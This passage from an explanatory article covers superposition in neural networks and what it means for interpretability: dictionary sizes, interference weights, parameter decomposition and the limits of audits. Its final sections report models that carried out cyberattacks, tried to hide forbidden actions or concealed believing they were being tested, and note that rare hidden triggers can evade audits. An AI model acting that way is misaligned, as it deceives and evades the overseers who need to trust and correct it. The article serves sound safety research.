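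In one late layer, 21 letter units made up 20% of the dense units, so there were about 105 in total. They add at least ten active features to the average token, enough to cause problems for the designs in the table. But dense units mostly come in pairs that point in opposite directions along the same line, so about 50 dimensions could hold them all without overlap, and s would then count only the sparse features. Computing many new features that are often true is harder, because reading them off linearly takes nearly one neuron per feature.

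### Related features and unequal frequencies

The theorems do not assume that features occur independently, since they cover combinations of up to s active features however often each combination occurs. It is mainly the toy experiments that assume independence, because they draw each input separately. But Elhage and colleagues varied how often features occur together in their storage experiments, and found that features that often do tend to take directions at right angles, while features that rarely do tend to take opposite directions.

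Prieto and colleagues found a different pattern in networks trained to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in each Wikipedia passage. Related words got overlapping directions, and the interference between them often improved reconstruction. One network reconstructed "Beatles" poorly when it was the only word present, but related words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. A negative bias and a ReLU suppressed most false alarms when the related words appeared without "Beatles". Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier result to the structure of text, where a few patterns account for much of the variation.

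Such overlaps help to reconstruct words but could harm computation. In the constructions, stray contributions have random signs or fall on random neurons, so averaging reduces them. A read-off for "Beatles" that partly relies on the band members' names would be wrong in the same direction whenever a text mentions only the names. Random directions may also be a poor model of what networks learn from correlated data. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) retrained toy networks from different starting points and found that the similarity between the resulting arrangements was about 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs and 0.80 to 0.92 for strongly patterned ones.

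The theorems also give every feature the same accuracy, while training favours common features. In a network with 800 hidden dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as represented if a read-off explained at least half of its variation. A linear read-off was enough for the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. The remaining 5,400 or so presumably did not reach that threshold with either. Real networks can likewise leave many ANDs uncomputed. If two features each occur independently on one token in 10,000, they occur together on one in 100 million, so computing their AND would barely lower the training loss.

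### One direction per feature

All the constructions read each feature with fixed weights, so each feature must have a fixed direction. The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis is that many of the properties a network represents have fixed directions, and the strong form is that all of them do. The theorems need only the weak form for the features they cover, but counting everything a network computes would require something close to the strong form.

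The weekday circle shows what goes wrong when features share too few dimensions. If the seven days lay at equal angles on a perfect circle, even the best linear read-off for one day would be off by 0.40 on some days. A cutoff could just barely separate that day from the others, but the error is far larger than the constructions assume. A circle can still fit the linear picture, because two graded directions describe any point on it. Shi and colleagues also point to quantities that vary along curved surfaces, and conclude that nobody yet knows how common the alternatives to single directions are.

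Directions whose meaning changes with the text are a more serious problem. Sun and colleagues found pairs of dense units that seemed to track "casino facts" against "looking for a buyer" in one text, and "healthcare" against "press conference" in another. They shifted the model's activations along these directions and had a language model judge which of the two concepts the continuation matched. For the most responsive pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when its examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The units might still represent general properties that are hard to name. If their meaning does depend on context, one direction can serve many features, but reading any of them takes a nonlinear step that combines the direction with the context, which uses neurons.

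### A few thousand neurons

The growth rates describe very wide layers, but the four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 3,072 neurons per layer. At that width, with ε = 0.25 and a constant of 1, the universal AND formula log⁸ m/ε² would guarantee the ANDs of fewer than four features, whereas using one neuron per pair would cover 78 features. Most of the gap comes from slack in the proof, since the worked example and Newgas's trained network did far better with fewer neurons, though without a guarantee for every input.

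The design for lists has smaller hidden factors, but they still matter even for its simplest task, putting features in a new order. With the width 5√m·ln m used earlier, 3,072 neurons would handle about 5,200 features. By a rough calculation, interference would wrongly switch on about 100 neurons when only 17 should be on. A higher rounding cutoff would remove most of these errors, but the layer would still handle fewer than two features per neuron. The Boolean correction layer and the rotation test showed that the designs with many layers do no better at this scale.

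### What attention and residual connections change

The lower bound on parameters applies to any architecture, including attention, but the constructions use only stacks of ReLU layers. Adler and Shavit leave open whether other components could give significantly better growth rates on other problems. For the tasks they study, other components could improve the growth rates only slightly.

Attention could make sparsity easier to achieve. A text of 1,000 tokens gives each layer 1,000 activation vectors, and attention can move features between them, so a model could spread its active features over many positions. Attention also scores pairs of positions by multiplying values read from their activation vectors, and the product of two on-or-off features is their AND. Extra positions don't raise the capacity limit from counting, since the same weights process all of them.

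Residual connections let a feature skip a layer without being recomputed, but its errors skip the layer too. In a plain stack, a correction layer replaces the old activations with clean ones, whereas in a residual network it has to cancel the noise by writing its negative. Random overlaps in the residual path can also add linear terms to a layer's task, which misled the first study of compressed computation. The layers are also not square. In the four-layer model, 768 dimensions feed 3,072 neurons, which write back to 768 dimensions, so the two matrices hold 4.7 million weights instead of the 9.4 million in a square matrix of width 3,072.

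Most language models also rescale activations to a standard length before each layer, so an active feature's value depends on how many others are active. If 25 features with nearly perpendicular directions of length 1 are active, their sum has a length of about 5, and rescaling it to length 1 leaves each feature with a value of about 0.2. With 100 active, each has a value of about 0.1. A cutoff of 0.1 would be halfway between absent and present in the first case, but about equal to the value for present in the second. Models may also use this rescaling to compute. In Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found a pair of dense units that affects how uncertain the model's predictions are, and most of the effect disappeared when they froze the rescaling.

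## What this implies for taking networks apart and auditing them

If a network computes in superposition, its parts don't correspond to individual neurons. Anyone taking it apart has to decide how many parts to look for and how to distinguish connections that do something from by-products of parts sharing neurons. The theory is relevant to both decisions, but its conclusions are less certain than its formulas make them look.

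### How large a feature dictionary should be

An analyst who trains a sparse autoencoder has to choose in advance how many units its dictionary will have. Adler and Shavit conclude that a network's parameter count is a good estimator of the number of features it computes. A square weight matrix for a layer of width n has n² parameters, so a dictionary meant to list everything the layer computes should grow with the square of the width. Doubling the width would require nearly four times as many units, whereas a fixed number of units per neuron would only double the dictionary.

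For 10,000 neurons, the counting bound allows about 17 million arbitrary ANDs at 8 bits per weight, and the n^(3/2) limit of the correction layer by Hänni and colleagues allows about a million features. The largest published dictionaries are of similar size. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Bushnaq and colleagues cite one with 16 million units for a layer of GPT-4. Their own decomposition of a small model's weights had far fewer parts.

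| Source | What was taken apart | Parts available | Parts in use | Parts active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Activations of one layer | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | under 300 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Activations of one layer | 4.2 million | 2.7 million | under 300 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Activations of one layer | 33.6 million | 11.7 million | under 300 |
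| Bushnaq and colleagues | 24 weight matrices, four-layer model | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205 |

The number of dictionary units in use for Claude 3 Sonnet was still rising at the largest dictionary size, so these runs don't show where it would level off. Templeton and colleagues also found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. They counted a unit as dead if it never switched on in a sample of 10 million tokens. A feature that occurs on one token in 100 million would have about a 10% chance of appearing in that sample, so this test can't separate rare features from useless units.

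The quadratic rule also has problems. A dictionary for a middle layer has to cover everything that earlier layers wrote into the residual connection, so the relevant count is all the weights up to that point. Twenty layers at the limit would produce about 340 million features. The bound is also an upper limit for arbitrary features, and real models may have far fewer. The weights of the four-layer model split into about one piece per 2,800 weights. At that rate, a square matrix for 10,000 neurons would have about 36,000 pieces, about 300 times fewer than the units in use in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

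However, a network's weights can split into few pieces even when its activations contain many features. In Newgas's universal AND network, the input matrix splits exactly into 100 pieces, one for each input feature, and an input with three active features needs only three of them. The layer still makes 4,950 ANDs readable. Those ANDs would show up as separate pieces only in the next matrix, and only if that matrix read them.

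### Weights that exist only because neurons are shared

Even with a perfect dictionary of features, an analyst would still have to explain the connections between them. The analyst can compute the weight from one feature to another, called a virtual weight, by multiplying the first feature's direction through the network's matrices and taking the dot product of the result with the second feature's direction. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that these weights must contain stray values because the features share dimensions.

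If a network only has to copy three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart, each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the other two. Six of the nine virtual weights are interference, which changes the values read off but doesn't help with the copying.

Olah and colleagues trained a network to copy 100 features, each active 2% of the time, through 20 numbers. Only 100 of its 10,000 virtual weights are useful. If all the feature directions have length 1, the other 9,900, called interference weights, must have a typical size of at least 0.2. The researchers also trained a second copy from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

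In this example an analyst could ignore small weights, but that fails when the network computes something more varied than a copy. Olah and colleagues also put 128 features into 16 dimensions and trained the network to imitate a random sparse matrix followed by a ReLU. The useful weights then had many different sizes, and the interference weights overlapped with them in size.

The researchers consider two ways to separate real weights from interference. One compares each weight with the value it would have in a larger network without the bottleneck. The other deletes the weight and measures whether the loss goes up. Both take too much computation at scale because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the dictionary size. Thirty million features have about 10¹⁵ pairs, and the researchers worry that large models will eventually need billions of features.

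*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applied the deletion test to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The transformer was expanded into 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". Along the direct path from the current token to the output, the largest weight from "IN" favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

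Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss from roughly 3.3 by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. The weights with the largest effects were nearly all helpful. But tens of millions of helpful weights remained, far more than the original model has parameters. An estimated 2.4% of the weights provided 90% of the benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights for a one-layer model.

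The counting argument shows that 2.9 million parameters can't hold tens of millions of independently chosen weights, so the helpful weights must follow some shorter pattern. This supports Turner and colleagues' suspicion that a different set of basic units would give a sparser description. But people might not be able to read that description, since the original parameters are also a short description and are hard to read.

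Olah and colleagues think that an analyst concerned with alignment can probably leave out interference weights because training did not favour them, though they aren't fully convinced. The case for leaving them out is weaker for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can exploit a connection whether or not it was useful in training. They mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

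### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

A sparse autoencoder describes activations but reveals little about how the network produces them. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights and writes them as a sum of components, each meant to be one mechanism. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and as few as possible should be needed on any one input. In the large network that Linsefors and Bushnaq built by hand, the weights are such a sum, with one term for each small network it computes.

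The January 2025 version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output and kept the few that contributed most. It recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including features stored in superposition and computations spread over several layers. It also separated the functions in the compressed computation model, although the correct decomposition of that model became less clear once researchers traced the model's advantage to its mixing term. The method was hard to scale because every component was as large as the whole network.

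Stochastic parameter decomposition, from later in 2025, made the components much smaller. It splits each matrix into rank-one pieces, and a second network learns to predict how important each piece is on each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, which leaves pieces of importance 1 unchanged, and checks that the output barely changes.

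The random scaling catches pieces that cancel. Suppose that on some input one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removed all the supposedly unneeded pieces together would discard them. But removing just one shifts the output by 3, so the method has to count both as needed. Christensen and Smith used the stochastic version to recover induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in a small transformer trained on a toy task.

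The successor that Bushnaq and colleagues applied to the four-layer language model searches for the most damaging scaling of the unneeded pieces instead of drawing it at random. With all its pieces switched on, the decomposition performed as well as a model trained with 82% of the original's compute. With random scaling of the unneeded pieces, this fell to 27%. For comparison, the figure for GPT-4 with a single layer replaced by the 16-million-unit dictionary was 10%, though the two models may not have used their training compute equally well. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited weights by hand to rewrite the part of the model that predicts emoticons, which is stronger evidence that the pieces do something than a plausible label would be.

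A long search still found settings of the unneeded pieces that destroyed the model's output. Even a correct decomposition of a network in superposition should break under a long enough search, so this result alone doesn't show that the decomposition is wrong. Suppose 557 inactive small networks each leak an independent error of similar size into an active one. With random signs, the errors add up to about 24 times the typical error. An adversary who keeps only the errors that push in the same direction can reach about 220 times the typical error, which is about nine times the random total. Bushnaq and colleagues also don't regard complete robustness as desirable, which leaves open how robust a good decomposition should be.

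Olah and colleagues raise a more basic objection: shared weights may not be sums of components at all. If two features lie in opposite directions on one line, a network that has to double both needs only a single weight of 2. Two components that each doubled their own feature would add up to a weight of 4. One could call the shared weight a single component, but they argue that this becomes less natural when features share weights only partly.

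Another approach is to train networks that are easier to take apart. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models whose weights are mostly zero. Turner and colleagues note that sparser weights reduce capability, and that a replication found that some of the small circuits extracted from such models do not faithfully represent what the models compute.

### The view that neurons are already readable

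In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that none of this untangling is necessary. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron poles (the two signs of a neuron's output, counted separately) had one main job, and about 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata also retrained an early image network at sizes that differed by up to a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, and did not take on unrelated ones.

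This conflicts with the constructions more directly than a low count of weight pieces does. In Adler and Shavit's design for a million features, each neuron serves about 200 unrelated features. But if one of the 200 were much more common than the rest, it would supply most of the examples an auditor sees, and the neuron would seem to respond mainly to that feature. Cammarata adds that the percentages depend on the cutoff below which weak activations are ignored.

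*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports the argument by showing that few activations matter. In one model, removing the weakest 92% raised the loss by 2.9%. However, we would expect a similar result under superposition, because the rounding step in Adler and Shavit's network also discards weak activations as noise. The 2.9% rise may not be small either, since a 4.8% rise in the four-layer model was equivalent to losing 73% of the training compute.

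The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability was originally meant to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text is weaker evidence about its behaviour in those situations.

### Limits on pruning and distillation

Adler and Shavit also present their bound as a limit on compression, whether by quantization (fewer bits per weight), pruning (removing weights) or distillation (training a smaller network to imitate a larger one). For example, a network that must be able to compute any ordered list of 1,000 ANDs needs about 19,000 bits of parameters. A 64-by-64 matrix holds 32,768 bits at 8 bits per weight, which is above that minimum. At 4 bits per weight it holds only 16,384, so there are some lists it cannot compute.

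Storing a pruned network also requires storing the positions of the remaining weights. Keeping a tenth of the weights in a square matrix of width 10,000 leaves 10 million weights, which take 80 million bits at 8 bits each. Their positions take another 47 million bits, so pruning reduces the matrix's storage by 84% instead of 90%.

The bound covers a whole family of functions, so it is much less informative about how far one trained model can be compressed. A trained model may also have spare capacity. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work in which pruning and retraining removed about 90% of the parameters of vision models without loss of accuracy.

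The limit should matter most for models full of unrelated facts. Morris and colleagues filled language models with random text and found that they stored about 3.5 bits in each 16-bit parameter, so no method could shrink those models more than about 4.6 times without losing some of the text.

Average accuracy also makes compression look better than it is, because a model can lose many rare functions with little effect on the average. An audit of a distilled copy may therefore miss behaviour that only the original has.

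### What an audit can conclude

A complete list of a network's features could show that something is absent, whereas other tests mostly look for problems that somebody thought of. The counting bound makes such a list more feasible, because it limits the number of features to the scale of the parameter count, when it might otherwise be exponential. People need not do the work themselves either, since Templeton and colleagues already had a language model rate how well descriptions fitted their features.

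They found features related to deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code, and changing such features changed the model's output. But they caution against reading much into a feature's existence, since knowing about lies is different from lying. They also say that their list of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether it captures the model's computations.

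The missing features are likely to be the rare ones, which is a problem for auditors. A hidden behaviour with an unusual trigger might occur on one token in a billion, so a sample of 10 million tokens would have about a 1% chance of including it. Weight decomposition has the same weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues counted a piece as in use only if its average importance exceeded one in a million, so a piece that was essential on one token in 10 million would not count.

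Features on the list can mislead too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of untrained networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons found regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions. Shi and colleagues note that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several tests.

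Larger dictionaries produce more false positives. If an auditor searches 11.7 million features for any that track deception, a test with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand flags about 11,700 by chance. Intervening on the flagged features can rule these out, and Meloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. Even a correct list of features would not be enough, because a harmful behaviour could come from a combination of harmless features. The auditor would also need the connections between features, where interference weights would again be a problem.

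An audit by enumeration can therefore support a claim that a model has some mechanism, if an intervention confirms it, but not yet a claim that the model lacks one. Parameter decomposition comes closer in principle to supporting claims of absence, because it has to account for all the weights, including a remainder that should never affect the model's output. Its account of the four-layer model's weights was still far from complete.

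Two large interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete accounts of networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). It had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now favours work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

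Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Models have also carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to these incidents. A full account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce, but the update doesn't depend on a proof that it is impossible, and the capacity results don't prove that it is.

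Translating activations into text has made faster progress. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The method needs no list of features, but its training rewards accurate rebuilding, not truthful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by independent means. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
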